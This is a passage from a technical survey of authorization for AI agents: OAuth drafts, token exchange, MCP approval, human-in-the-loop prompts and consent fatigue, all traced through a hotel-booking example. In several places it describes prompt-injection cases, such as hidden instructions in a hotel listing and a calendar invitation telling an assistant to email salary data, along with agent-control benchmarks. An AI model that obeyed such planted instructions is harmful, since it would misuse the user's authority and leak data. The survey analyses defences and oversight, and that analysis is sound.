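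Researchers have tried to make the translation safer. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) proposes deriving permissions from slices of the user's request. Surapani and colleagues report that this yields narrower permissions than ordinary OAuth consent, but they warn that the slices can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt can be used to request excessive permissions. Another system, IBAC, lets its translator read only the user's message and a trusted contact list. McGuinness points out that the translator can still make mistakes, though not because of text the agent later reads on a web page.

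None of this is a general solution. In *From Scopes To Intent*, a talk at a 2026 developer conference on MCP, Hingnikar and Aguiar said that inferring intent "IS NOT a solved problem". Both work at Okta, which sells authorization products for agents and would benefit from being able to say the problem was solved.

### Four attempts to record what the user wanted

Several Internet-Drafts try to carry more of the user's intention into authorization. In *Agent Operation Authorization* (Liu, Zhu and Krishnan, 2026), the agent writes a detailed policy and the server keeps a signed record of the user's approval. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) implements the same idea with RAR and other OAuth extensions. Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) describes a new protocol in which a mission can stay in natural language,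 and *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) covers customer-service agents that people reach by phone or text message.

| Proposal | What the person sees | What is signed, and by whom | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent Operation Authorization (Liu and colleagues) | A sentence describing the operation | The agent signs its proposed policy; the authorization server signs the record of approval | Individual draft; the March 2026 version ran until 17 September |
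| Integration framework (Liu and colleagues) | The operation as the software interpreted it | The authorization server signs the record of approval | Individual draft; the July 2026 version runs until 7 January 2027 |
| AAuth (Hardt) | The mission in natural language and requests for access, with a chance to ask questions | The agent signs every request; a server signs the token that confirms consent | Individual draft; the August 2026 version runs until 7 February 2027 |
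| AAuth (Rosenberg and White) | The agent's stated reason and a description of each scope | No signed record of approval; the server issues a token | Individual draft; expired in April 2026 |

Ana signs nothing in any of these four drafts, and no working group has adopted them. But *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a series of online meetings in September at which the OAuth group examined whether some of OAuth's older assumptions still hold, including those about software that acts with less human involvement.

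#### The Liu drafts

In the March draft's example, a user tells an agent to add "something cheap" to a shopping cart on the night of 11 November. The agent turns the request into a policy in Rego, a language for access rules that software can evaluate, and sends the signed policy to the authorization server. The server shows the user a sentence that begins "Add items under $50 to cart". If she approves, the server issues a token with a record of the sentence, the click, the time and the session, and signs that record.

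This improves on a list of scopes because the user can see that "cheap" has become $50 and object if she meant $15. It also leaves a record of the wording she saw, in case of a later dispute. But the shop enforces the policy, which can differ from the sentence she read. The sample policy is a single line that checks only whether a transaction is at most $50. The token's expiry sets the deadline, but the line doesn't restrict the agent to the cart. A working policy would presumably be longer, but the draft's workflow goes from validating the policy to displaying the consent page without checking that the sentence matches the policy.

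By default, the agent also leaves the user's original words out of its request to the server, though it may include a reference to them, such as a hash (a short code computed from the text). Anyone who is later given the text can check it against the hash, but the server can't recover the text from the hash. Yet Liu and colleagues intend the audit trail to record what the user originally said. The token also has a label for how much interpretation took place, set to "medium" in the example. A server that never received the original words has little basis for choosing that label itself.

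In the July framework, the agent puts its Rego policy into `authorization_details`. If the server responds that user interaction is required, the agent opens a consent page in the user's browser and waits. Liu and colleagues treat the agent's code as trusted and the language model as untrusted. They argue that the model can't directly control authorization decisions, because every operation stays within a policy that the user approved. This holds for what the agent does after approval, but it is less convincing for the policy itself, since the framework relies on the model to work out which operations the task needs. The trusted code can check that €540 is a valid amount, but it can't check whether Ana would have chosen that amount.

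When a service refuses a request, it can list the permissions and conditions it would accept, and the agent writes a new request to match. This spares developers from programming in each service's rules. But the new request then reflects the service's terms as well as what Ana asked for, and the service's operator can set those terms to require broad access.

The evidence of consent can also reduce the user's privacy. The record travels inside the token, where services may log it, so the July draft recommends identifiers over natural-language descriptions that might contain personal information. A record that gives only "operation 4471" protects Ana's privacy but is poor evidence of what she understood. The framework's simpler configurations, which use tokens set up in advance or assigned by an administrator, involve no user consent.

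#### Hardt's AAuth

Hardt, who edited the 2012 OAuth standard, proposes a different protocol, in which a "person server" represents the user. The user can choose to have the agent propose a mission in natural language. The server then evaluates later requests for access based on the mission and what the agent has done so far. Ana's server could therefore take into account her wish to stay near her meeting, even though the hotel request has no field for it. During approval, Ana can question the agent, and the agent can explain or change its request.

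This avoids reducing the whole task to rules at the start, but someone still has to interpret the mission each time. Hardt allows a human or an AI to do this. If an AI decides, a second model checks whether the first interpreted Ana's instructions correctly, and both may misinterpret the same sentence in the same way. If Ana decides, the answers to her questions come from the agent whose request she is assessing.

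In an earlier companion draft, *AAuth Mission* (Hardt, 2026), an authority "approves and enriches" the agent's proposal, so the text governing the task can include more than the agent suggested. In *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*, McGuinness welcomes the mission's move into the main protocol, where tokens can refer to it and a log can record its history. The design is still changing quickly, and Hardt went from version 01 in the spring to version 10 by August.

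McGuinness's own July 2026 draft stays closer to OAuth. It records the approver's consent and puts a "mission" claim in every access token so that a service can connect the token to a task. The server issues new tokens only while the mission's status allows it. The draft leaves checks on individual actions to a separate, optional layer.

#### Rosenberg and White's AAuth

Someone who phones a company's support line has no browser for approving an agent's access, so Rosenberg and White have the agent ask for personal details, such as a name, a date of birth and the last digits of a social security number. The authorization server issues a token if the combination matches a customer. This is meant to keep a model that invents a detail from opening someone else's account, since an invented combination will rarely belong to a real person. The agent can still misunderstand what the caller wants,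 even if it identifies them correctly.

For more sensitive actions, the agent submits the scopes it wants and a "reason", which the server must display word for word. The server also shows the service's own description of each scope. This is sensible because the reviewer can compare the agent's explanation with an independent account of the access. But in the draft's main example, a funds transfer, the reviewer is a member of the company's support staff, not the customer. The draft was also far from complete when it expired, and its account of the central token request begins "Details to be filled in".

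### Whether approval covers the agent's later choices

All of these proposals except Hardt's missions assume, to some degree, that a person who approves a structured request has also approved what the agent does within it. The way people delegate to each other offers some support for this. If Ana gave a human travel agent €540 and the dates, she would normally accept the booking even if she would have picked another hotel. People delegate because they don't want to make every choice, and approving a range of outcomes is a good way to delegate.

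But suppose the assistant books a non-refundable room for €535, an hour's journey from Ana's meeting. The booking satisfies every field in the request. Ana gave the assistant authority to make it, but she never considered the cancellation terms or the journey, because the request didn't mention them. A human travel agent would probably have asked about both, or known that business travellers care about them. McGuinness points out in *Authorization Is the Other Half of Executable Intent* that an AI agent takes nothing as understood unless it is stated.

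Adding fields for cancellation and distance will help with the conditions people can foresee, but each field makes the page longer and less likely to get a careful reading. The request could instead name the exact hotel, room and price, so that Ana's approval would cover the choice itself. But the assistant could write such a request only after searching, so it would have to ask her in the middle of the task.

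An attacker can also exploit the choices that a request leaves open. Hidden instructions in a hotel listing might steer the assistant towards that hotel. The payment stays under €540 and goes through the approved service, so no server has a reason to refuse it.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between proving that the holder of a key signed something and proving that a person understood and intended a particular result. Existing technology does the first reliably, but the second remains an open problem. They argue that more cryptography won't solve it, because a model's reasoning lies between the task a person approved and the final action. The evidence in the Liu drafts is even weaker on this point because the key belongs to the authorization server, so a signature shows only that the server recorded a click beneath a particular sentence. That is useful in a dispute about whether Ana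 approved a €540 limit, but much less useful in one about whether she wanted this hotel.

### Limits that hold when the agent misreads

A good reply to much of this is that the system may not need to understand Ana perfectly. If the hotel's service enforces a maximum price, an approved recipient and an expiry time, a misunderstanding can cost her only a limited amount. McGuinness makes this case in *Mission Shaping Is Not Enough*, calling the approach containment. For open-ended tasks, he would rely mainly on narrow credentials, controlled access to tools, and human approval before irreversible actions, and would use the stated mission more as a record.

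The best evidence he cites is IBAC's results on AgentDojo, a test in which agents meet hidden malicious instructions while working. In strict mode, which limited permissions to specific recipients and resources, IBAC blocked all 240 attacks. In permissive mode, some attacks succeeded because broad permissions happened to cover what the attacker wanted. These results concern deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often an honest misreading stays within the limits. But they support the general point that a narrow permission can work even when the agent's reasoning is completely wrong.

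Surapani and colleagues illustrate the same mechanism with a calendar example. An assistant is summarising a week of meetings when it reads an invitation containing an instruction to email salary information to an outside address. The system blocks the email because the task covered only reading the calendar, so it doesn't have to recognise the invitation as malicious.

Strict limits can also interrupt work. In IBAC's strict mode, the agent had to ask for extra permission even for predictable steps. McGuinness expects organisations to respond to such interruptions by loosening their standard permissions until they no longer restrict much. He compares this to Internet Explorer's "Trusted Sites" list, to which companies kept adding applications that didn't work under tighter settings.

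Some spending limits also don't cap the total. The sample policy in the March Liu draft checks each transaction separately, so an agent could make twenty purchases of $50 without breaking it. Payment mandates, which are signed statements of what an agent may spend, can address this for purchases, but someone still has to keep the running total. For example, Ana's 900-euro limit covers the train and the hotel together, but the train company and the hotel each see only their own request. Unless one service handles both payments, only the assistant is adding them up.

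Money is easier to count than information. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that limits how much an agent may learn, relative to its task, by combining information from several tools. Ana's assistant may need her calendar to choose her dates and a way to message the hotel about her arrival. If it explains a late check-in by mentioning her medical appointment, it has stayed within both permissions, and a price cap would not prevent the disclosure.

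## Asking the user again during a task

Suppose Ana's assistant finds the non-refundable room for €535 at three in the morning. The authorization code grant requires her to be at a browser, but several newer standards and drafts let software ask her during a task. They differ in who decides whether she needs to be asked.

### Approval on the user's phone

The most established method is Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, or CIBA, from the OpenID Foundation, which publishes sign-in standards built on OAuth. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, separate the device where someone uses a service from the device where they approve a request. For Ana, the flow would work like this:

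1. The assistant contacts the authorization server directly, without a browser. It sends the scopes it wants and one hint that identifies Ana, such as her email address. It can add a short "binding message" for her to read.
2. The server checks the request and replies at once with a reference number and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the specification's example.
3. The server contacts Ana, usually through her phone. She signs in there and approves or refuses.
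4. The assistant checks back every few seconds, or waits for the server to notify it.
5. If Ana approved, the assistant receives an access token and possibly a refresh token.

If Ana sleeps through the message, the request expires and the assistant gets no token. That is a safe default for a payment, but the room may no longer be available by morning.

The specification's examples are a bank teller, a call centre and a payment terminal. In all three, the customer is awake and knows why a request has arrived on their phone. The binding message depends on this, because it is typically a code, such as "W4SCT" in the sample request, that appears on both devices so that the customer can match them. At three in the morning, Ana has no second screen to compare. The assistant could write "Hotel, €535" instead, but the specification recommends short, plain text, which leaves little room for cancellation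 terms.

A client that knows Ana's email address could also send her unexpected requests. To prevent this, CIBA has an optional "user code", a secret that Ana gives the client for each request. But the client must not store the code, so an assistant working while she sleeps couldn't supply it.

### What the AIMS draft requires

The July 2026 version of the AIMS draft (Kasselman et al.) has a short section titled "Human in the Loop". Under that section, an authorization server MAY conclude that the access an agent requests needs explicit confirmation from the user. If so, it SHOULD refuse the request or get further authorization from the user. In IETF documents, MAY means optional, so a server that never asks the user still conforms.

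The authorization server can also evaluate only the requests it receives. If the assistant already holds a token for hotel payments up to €540, it can usually book the €535 room without contacting the server again. The draft's human check therefore applies mainly when an agent requests new access, and much less when it makes a questionable choice with access it already has.

The draft is stricter about confirmation inside the agent's own interface. Many assistants show a box that asks something like "Book this room?" and wait for a click. Kasselman and colleagues write that the agent MUST NOT treat such a click as sufficient authorization by itself, and SHOULD turn it into an OAuth authorization event, for instance through CIBA. This is a good rule, because the hotel can't see the click and would have to rely on the assistant's report of it. But Ana may then have to confirm the same booking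 twice, once in the assistant and once on her phone.

The draft acknowledges that CIBA fits this job poorly because it "only accounts for client initiation", while confirmation may become necessary in the middle of a task. Lombardo, one of the draft's six authors, explains in *Assembly Required* that the client has to start the CIBA flow and the service holding the resource can't. The hotel's system records that the rate is non-refundable but can't send Ana a CIBA request. The assistant can send one but may not detect that it should, and it is even less likely to ask if hidden text on a web page has taken control of it.

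The working group that later adopted the draft had not settled where these approvals belong. According to the minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026) meeting on 3 June, later approvals might fit better in the application than in the authorization protocol, but there was "some debate here".

### Letting the service ask

*OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge* (Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) proposes reversing the direction, so that the service can require approval for one particular operation. McGuinness and three of the AIMS authors wrote it. The hotel's system would refuse the booking and return a signed challenge that describes the operation and why it needs approval. The assistant would pass the challenge, unchanged, to a client, such as an app on Ana's phone. The client would send it to the authorization server, which would obtain approval and issue a token for that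 operation only. In the draft's example, the operation is a £5,000 payment and the token lasts two minutes.

This fixes a weakness of structured requests, where the assistant may write the text that Ana approves. Here the service supplies the description, and neither the client nor the authorization server may base a decision on the agent's own unprotected description. But the hotel chooses what to include and has little incentive to draw attention to a strict cancellation policy. It also chooses whether to send a challenge. Services will probably send one when they might bear the loss, as with a disputed payment, and less often when only the customer would mind.

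The challenge also doesn't guarantee that a person answers it. The authorization server picks the "approving party", which can be the user, another owner of the data, an administrator or a "policy authority". This lets a colleague approve the request when Ana's assistant needs the colleague's file. But if the server's policy already permits the operation, it can issue the token without further interaction. The fields that the draft requires in the token identify the operation but not who approved it, so the hotel can't necessarily tell whether Ana approved it or the server did so automatically. The proposal is an individual draft that expires on 27 December 2026.

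### Tool approval and elicitation in MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two ways to involve the user during a task, both outside OAuth's consent screen. The first is tool approval. According to MCP's *Tools* (2026) page, there SHOULD always be a human who can deny a tool call, and applications SHOULD ask the user to confirm operations and show them what is about to be sent. But the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model", so the assistant's maker decides which calls to ask the user about.

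A server can label its tools with notes on how they behave, which might help an assistant tell harmless calls from risky ones. Clients MUST treat these notes as untrusted unless they trust the server, since a malicious server could label a destructive tool as harmless. The calendar server receives the same tool call whether Ana approved it or never saw it.

The second way is elicitation, in which the server asks the question. Suppose the hotel's MCP server needs Ana to say whether she will accept a non-refundable rate. It returns a request for input instead of a result. The assistant shows Ana the question and then repeats the call with her answer. Before July 2026, servers commonly kept the interrupted call open while they waited. Now, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains, the server gives the client a value to send back with the answer and doesn't have to keep track of the call in the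 meantime, which suits people who take hours to reply.

Elicitation has two modes, and the Model Context Protocol forbids a server from using one that the client doesn't support. In form mode, the answer passes through the assistant. The sample reply contains only the word "accept" and the requested data, so the server has to trust that a person supplied them. URL mode sends the user to a web page instead. nbarbettini and Dawson proposed it in *URL mode elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions* for passwords, payments and authorization with other companies, to keep sensitive data away from the client. NIST warns that an agent could use elicitation to ask for the user's credentials and then impersonate her. Under the AIMS rule, a form answer would not authorise the booking, but a web page could take Ana through an OAuth approval.

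### Writing the requirement into the token

Prompts in an assistant protect Ana only if the assistant shows them. Cruz (2026), in *Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0*, puts the requirement for human approval into the access token, where the service can enforce it. The draft's example looks like this:

```json
"oversight": {
  "requires_human_approval_for": ["cms.publish", "execute.payment"],
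  "approval_reference": "policy-id"
}
```

After the usual token checks, the service matches the requested operation to an action that the token permits. If that action is also on the approval list, the service MUST NOT complete it automatically. It returns a 403 with the error `aap_approval_required` and SHOULD indicate where to request approval. The authorization server signs the token, so the agent can't delete the requirement or avoid it by rewording its request.

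The service compares action names exactly, which makes the list easy to get wrong. If the hotel's `booking.confirm` action also charges the card, a list that names only `execute.payment` won't stop the charge. The list in the example also has no price threshold, so the same rule would cover a €3 coffee and a €535 room.

A bigger gap in Cruz's draft is that it doesn't define how to prove to a service that someone has approved a payment. It leaves the approval mechanism out of scope. The original token still lists the payment as needing approval, so the service needs some other proof before it accepts a second attempt. A transaction challenge could supply that proof. The draft's field names are also inconsistent. One passage uses `requires_approval_for`, while another relies on `oversight.level`, which is missing from the examples. Cruz is the draft's only author, and it expired on 6 August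 2026.

| Mechanism | Who decides to ask | Who answers | What the service can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIBA | The agent, as the client | The user | An access token |
| AIMS draft | The authorization server, when an agent requests access | The user | An access token |
| Transaction challenge | The service | The user, another person or an automated policy | A token for one operation |
| MCP tool approval | The assistant's maker, sometimes with the user's settings | The user | Nothing |
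| MCP elicitation (form mode) | The MCP server | The user, through the assistant | The assistant's report of the answer |
| Agent Authorization Profile | The operator that registered the agent | A person, by an unspecified method | The requirement, but no standard proof of approval |

The only way Ana can influence whether she is asked again is through her assistant's settings, if it has any. In the other rows, software or an organisation decides.

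### Consent fatigue

These mechanisms provide little oversight if Ana approves whatever appears on her phone. NIST warns that relying too heavily on human approval creates a "severe risk of consent fatigue". It compares this to "MFA bombing", in which an attacker sends repeated sign-in notifications until the victim accepts one. If agents ask too often, people could get into the habit of pressing "allow" just to keep the work moving. The approvals would then no longer support accountability, because the record would show Ana agreeing to things she never considered.

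NIST gives no figures, but Anthropic has published some for Claude Code, its coding agent, which can ask before it runs commands or changes files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97% by August 2026. By then, 62% of users had also at some point either used the mode that bypasses the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

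Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer might approve 97% of them, and a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence, because the researchers knew which command the reviewer should have refused. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

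Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These rates may not apply directly to Ana. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect differences between the people who had short and long sessions. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with an automated check. And a hotel price is easier to judge than a shell command. Even so, a miss rate of 86% among professionals who knew they were in a study is high enough that a standard shouldn't count a click as careful review.

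### One reviewer and 400 requests

Organisations may assign an employee to approve agents' actions. Suppose one reviewer receives 400 requests in an eight-hour day, and four of them (1%) should be refused.

The reviewer has 72 seconds for each request if they take no breaks and do no other work. Reading each one for 20 seconds would take two hours and 13 minutes in total. Spending two minutes on each, perhaps enough to look up what an unfamiliar action does, would take more than 13 hours.

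In Anthropic's experiment, the detection rate was 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% for the rest. At those rates, if the bad requests arrive evenly through the day, the reviewer catches about 0.26 of them a day, or roughly one every four days. The reviewer approves the other 15 that arrive in those four days.

### Fewer prompts, plans and policies

One response is to ask the user only about rare actions with serious consequences. The decline over a session supports this. But the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts, so asking less often is not enough. The prompt also has to give the person something they can judge. "€535, no refund, an hour from your meeting" would probably make Ana stop and think, whereas a scope name wouldn't. Someone also has to list the serious actions in advance, and may not consider a non-refundable booking serious.

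Another option is for the user to approve a plan before the work starts. NIST mentions "flight plans" for agents as a way to reduce consent fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject a plan because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but they are at least reading the plans. For Ana, a plan could include "ask me before booking anything I can't cancel".

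As with missions written in natural language, something must judge whether each later step fits the plan. Anthropic's engineers found this difficult with the automated check that now replaces most approval prompts in Claude Code. In most of the misses they examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said earlier as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

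That check is an example of the third reply, letting a policy decide. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in August. In earlier tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses. Anthropic acknowledges that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

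At those rates, the software in the illustration would flag about five requests a day, of which about three should be refused. If the software blocks all five, fewer than one bad request a day gets through. If it sends them to the reviewer, who still catches only 17%, more than three get through, which is hardly better than having no check. A reviewer with only five requests a day should do much better, but even one who catches 80% would let through about twice as many bad requests as automatic blocking, while allowing one or two harmless requests that the software would have blocked.

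When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route, and the software asks the user only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If there is no user to ask, the process ends instead. An assistant built this way could skip the non-refundable room and keep searching while Ana slept, if someone had written a rule against bookings she can't cancel. Anthropic supplies more than twenty default blocking rules, which users can change, but they cover code and data, so Ana would have to think of the hotel rule herself.

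## How tokens record a chain of delegation

Ana approved her assistant, but another company's agent finds the hotel room and pays for it. The assistant isn't allowed to share its access token, so the other agent needs its own. Ideally, that token would also show the hotel who the booking is for and which agents handled it.

OAuth records a chain of delegation through token exchange, which the IETF published as RFC 8693 in 2020. Newer drafts extend it to a company's internal systems and to requests that pass from one company to another.

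### Trading one token for another

In *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), a piece of software sends the authorization server a token it already has and gets back a different one. For the hotel booking, this could work as follows:

1. The assistant gives the hotel agent its task, along with a token that represents Ana.
2. The hotel agent sends that token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, which identifies the party the request is for. It can add an `actor_token` to identify itself. It can also name the service it wants to use and the scopes it wants.
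3. The server validates each token and applies its operator's policy.
4. The server returns a new token. If the token's scopes differ from the ones the hotel agent requested, the server must list them.

The operator can accept requests from clients that don't authenticate, though Jones and colleagues warn that anyone who steals a token could then exchange it for other tokens. The old token stays valid after the exchange, and revoking it doesn't necessarily revoke the new one.

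Ana takes no part in these steps. The hotel agent contacts the server directly, without a browser, so the exchange can happen while she sleeps. The server could request her approval first, for instance through CIBA, but the RFC doesn't include a step for this. The RFC also allows the server to issue a refresh token when the client needs to keep working after the user has left.

The operator's policy also determines whether authority narrows as it passes from one agent to the next, which is called attenuation. The RFC suggests using scopes to limit abuse and mentions that the new token might have narrower scopes than the old one, but it has no rule against a new token that permits more. An operator could give the hotel agent every scope the assistant has and still conform, even if the agent only needs to book a room.

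If an agent asks for several scopes at several services in a single request, the request covers every scope at every service. An agent that wanted only to read Ana's airline booking and pay the hotel could therefore end up with permission to pay the airline too.

### What the hotel sees

Token exchange supports both impersonation, where the token identifies only Ana, and delegation, where it also identifies the agent acting for her. The server's operator decides which kind of token to issue, even if the agent has supplied an actor token.

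The RFC adds fields for delegation, called claims, to JSON Web Tokens. The existing `sub` (subject) claim identifies the person the token is about. The new `act` (actor) claim identifies whoever is acting for that person, and `may_act` identifies someone allowed to become the actor.

Suppose all the companies involved rely on one authorization server. The assistant first gets a token that the hotel agent will accept:

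```json
{
  "iss": "https://as.travel.example",
  "aud": "https://hotel-agent.example",
  "exp": 1800000000,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "hotel.search hotel.book",
  "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "https://hotel-agent.example" }
}
```

Here `iss` is the server that issued the token, `aud` is the service that may accept it, and `exp` is its expiry time. The hotel agent then exchanges this token for one that works at the hotel:

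```json
{
  "iss": "https://as.travel.example",
  "aud": "https://api.hotel.example",
  "exp": 1800000000,
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "scope": "hotel.book",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://hotel-agent.example",
    "act": { "sub": "https://assistant.example" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the hotel agent, and the claim nested inside it identifies the assistant, which acted earlier. A third agent would add a new outer `act` claim around these two. If the server left out both `act` claims, this would be a valid impersonation token.

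The `may_act` claim in the first token lets the server check that the hotel agent is an approved recipient. The claim is optional, and the server adds it, not Ana. The `act` claim doesn't show whether an actor is a person or a program. In the RFC's example, the actor is `admin@example.com`, which could be either. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an April draft, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors.

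Under the RFC, the hotel MUST consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to accept the booking. Earlier actors are "informational only". The hotel can therefore take into account Ana, the scope, the expiry time and the hotel agent, but not the assistant.

This keeps the decision simple for the hotel, which has probably never dealt with the assistant and can't independently check what it did. But suppose the hotel has learned that attackers took control of that assistant last week. The hotel can see from the token that the request came through the assistant, but it can't refuse access for that reason. Nor can it apply a rule such as "no more than two agents between us and the customer". Someone would have to apply such rules earlier, most likely the operator of the authorization server when deciding whether to issue the token.

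The chain in a token can also be false. In February 2026, a participant in the OAuth working group described "chain splicing", in which a compromised intermediary combines tokens from unrelated tasks to get a signed record of a delegation that never happened. The participant proposed that the server check that the tokens belong together.

### Whether token exchange keeps a record

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes a rival system, the Agent Identity Protocol, and criticises token exchange for producing a new token with "no record of the original authorization chain". This is not true in general, because Jones and colleagues describe nested `act` claims as a "history trail" that leads from the original request to the current actor, and the second token above includes such a trail.

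A narrower version of the criticism is correct. The server can leave the trail out. If included, the trail lists the agents' identities but not what each agent was allowed to do or why it passed the task on. The agents don't sign their own entries, so the hotel has to trust the server that issued the final token.

Several drafts try to fill these gaps. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that `act` captures only the identity of each actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the RFC permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving or validating the path. The draft proposes six profiles, some of which show a service only part of the chain. These proposals compete with many others. *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (DeCock, 2026) cites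 a count of more than 70 individual drafts before the OAuth working group.

### Inside one company

The hotel's booking system may consist of many programs, such as one that checks availability and another that charges the card. If they all pass the hotel agent's access token around, an attacker who takes over one program can reuse the token elsewhere. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), a working-group draft that the OAuth group plans to submit for approval in December, describes how to replace that token where requests enter the company's network.

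The replacement is a signed token for one transaction. It identifies the person, the purpose and the program that requested it, and it can include details that must not change during the transaction. The draft's example token covers a purchase of 100 Microsoft shares and is valid for six minutes. For Ana, the details could be the room, the dates and the price of €535. A compromised payment program couldn't raise the price to €5,350 without invalidating the signature.

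Transaction tokens also have a rule on scope, which token exchange lacks. The issuing service MUST keep the new token's scope within that of the original, and it must refuse the request if it can't determine the original scope. If a program later needs a replacement token, the replacement can't permit more than the token it replaces. It MUST also preserve the list of programs that requested earlier tokens, though the specification doesn't define how.

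A transaction token doesn't prove that the person named in it started the transaction. A program may start the transaction on a timer, for a user it selects from information it can access, and may identify that user with unsigned data. Tulshibagwale and colleagues themselves call this impersonation. The issuing service has to authenticate the program and decide whether to allow the request, but it doesn't have to ask the user. A hotel could harmlessly use this to send Ana's invoice overnight, but an agent that rebooked her room on a schedule would get the same kind of token. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adapts the format for agents but follows the same rules for issuing tokens.

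### From one company to another

A transaction token is valid only within the company or other group of systems that issued it. For requests that go outside it, Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* (Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues, 2026). According to DeCock, the IETF's steering group approved that draft this summer, and by August it was waiting for the RFC editor.

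Suppose the assistant's company and the hotel agent's company each have an authorization server. The assistant exchanges its token at its own company's server for a signed grant addressed to the hotel agent company's server. It presents the grant to that server and receives an access token for the hotel agent. If the hotel is a third company with its own server, the hotel agent repeats the process. The enterprise grant that lets an employer approve MCP connections follows the same pattern.

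The two companies must already trust each other, which usually means that the second server has the first one's public keys and accepts its authority to issue grants. Ana's assistant therefore can't use this method with an agent from a company that has no relationship with its own. This limits which agents can join the chain, but the companies set the limit without consulting Ana.

Either server may add, remove or change claims as the request crosses the boundary, because Ana may have a different account name at the second company and the first company may want to keep some details private. In the draft's example, a bank tells a payment company a customer's transaction limit but not that the customer has a premium account. *Txn-Token Chaining Profile* (Fletcher, 2026) applies the same principle to transaction tokens, so a partner receives the context it needs but not the company's internal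 credentials.

But a server may also remove the `act` claims. Schwenkschuster and colleagues treat the record of earlier services as optional and don't define a format for it. The hotel could then receive a token that correctly identifies Ana and the hotel agent but omits the assistant she approved.

Schwenkschuster and colleagues also give an example in which an email client gains access to another company's calendar application "without any additional user interaction". *Identity Continuation Assertion for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (McGuinness, 2026), which covers longer chains, also lets a server issue onward grants without making the user sign in again. Few people would want to sign in again for every service, but the sign-in page is where Ana could have learned that another company was involved.

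### Narrowing authority without a server

In token exchange, an agent has to ask a server for each new token. A macaroon, a type of token that researchers introduced in 2014, lets its holder narrow the authority it carries without asking a server. The assistant could add the condition "Lisbon only" before passing a macaroon to the hotel agent. It would compute a new signature from the condition and the macaroon's current signature, and pass on only the new one. The hotel agent can't recover the old signature, so it can add more conditions but can't remove "Lisbon only".

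Prakash points out that a service needs the original secret key to check a macaroon, and that anyone with that key can forge one. That may be acceptable inside one company, but Ana's assistant and an unfamiliar hotel shouldn't share a secret that lets either of them create new authority.

The Agent Identity Protocol avoids this with public-key signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of the private key can make. Whoever starts the task signs the first block with the permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations (three by default). Each agent that passes the task on adds a block that identifies the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a reason. In one of Prakash's examples, the spending limit falls from $5.00 to $0.50 and then to $0.10. A service that checks the chain rejects it if any block permits more than the one before.

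This is a better record than nested `act` claims because each agent signs its own step. However, an agent can write a misleading reason, and the optional final block, which reports the result and the cost, is the agent's own account of its work. The spending limit applies to each token separately, so an agent with a $5 limit could delegate to ten others and give each of them $5, unless some other system adds up the spending.

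Prakash tested the protocol with 600 attacks in six categories, and it stopped all of them. Ordinary signed tokens stopped 400. The 200 they missed either delegated too many times or left the reason blank. Ordinary tokens have no rules against either, so the comparison favours the new protocol. The tests ran on a single machine, and Prakash had not yet tried the protocol in a production system with real users.

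Holder attenuation protects Ana from a server operator who carelessly widens permissions, but it also removes a point where someone could refuse the new agent or ask Ana about it. With a macaroon or one of Prakash's tokens, the assistant can bring in the hotel agent without involving any server until the booking arrives. Prakash also allows a "human or system" to sign the first block, so the chain doesn't have to start with a person. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Liu and Li, 2026) proposes a similar kind of attenuation, in which a client passes on a subset of its own privileges.

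### Which standards would contain a hijacked agent

*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) asks whether an agent could exceed its authority if an attacker controlled everything its language model wrote. The paper derives eight requirements from this question and scores nine standards and token formats against them.

| Requirement | Meets it | Partly meets it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every delegation traces back to a human's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
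| Delegation can only narrow authority | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
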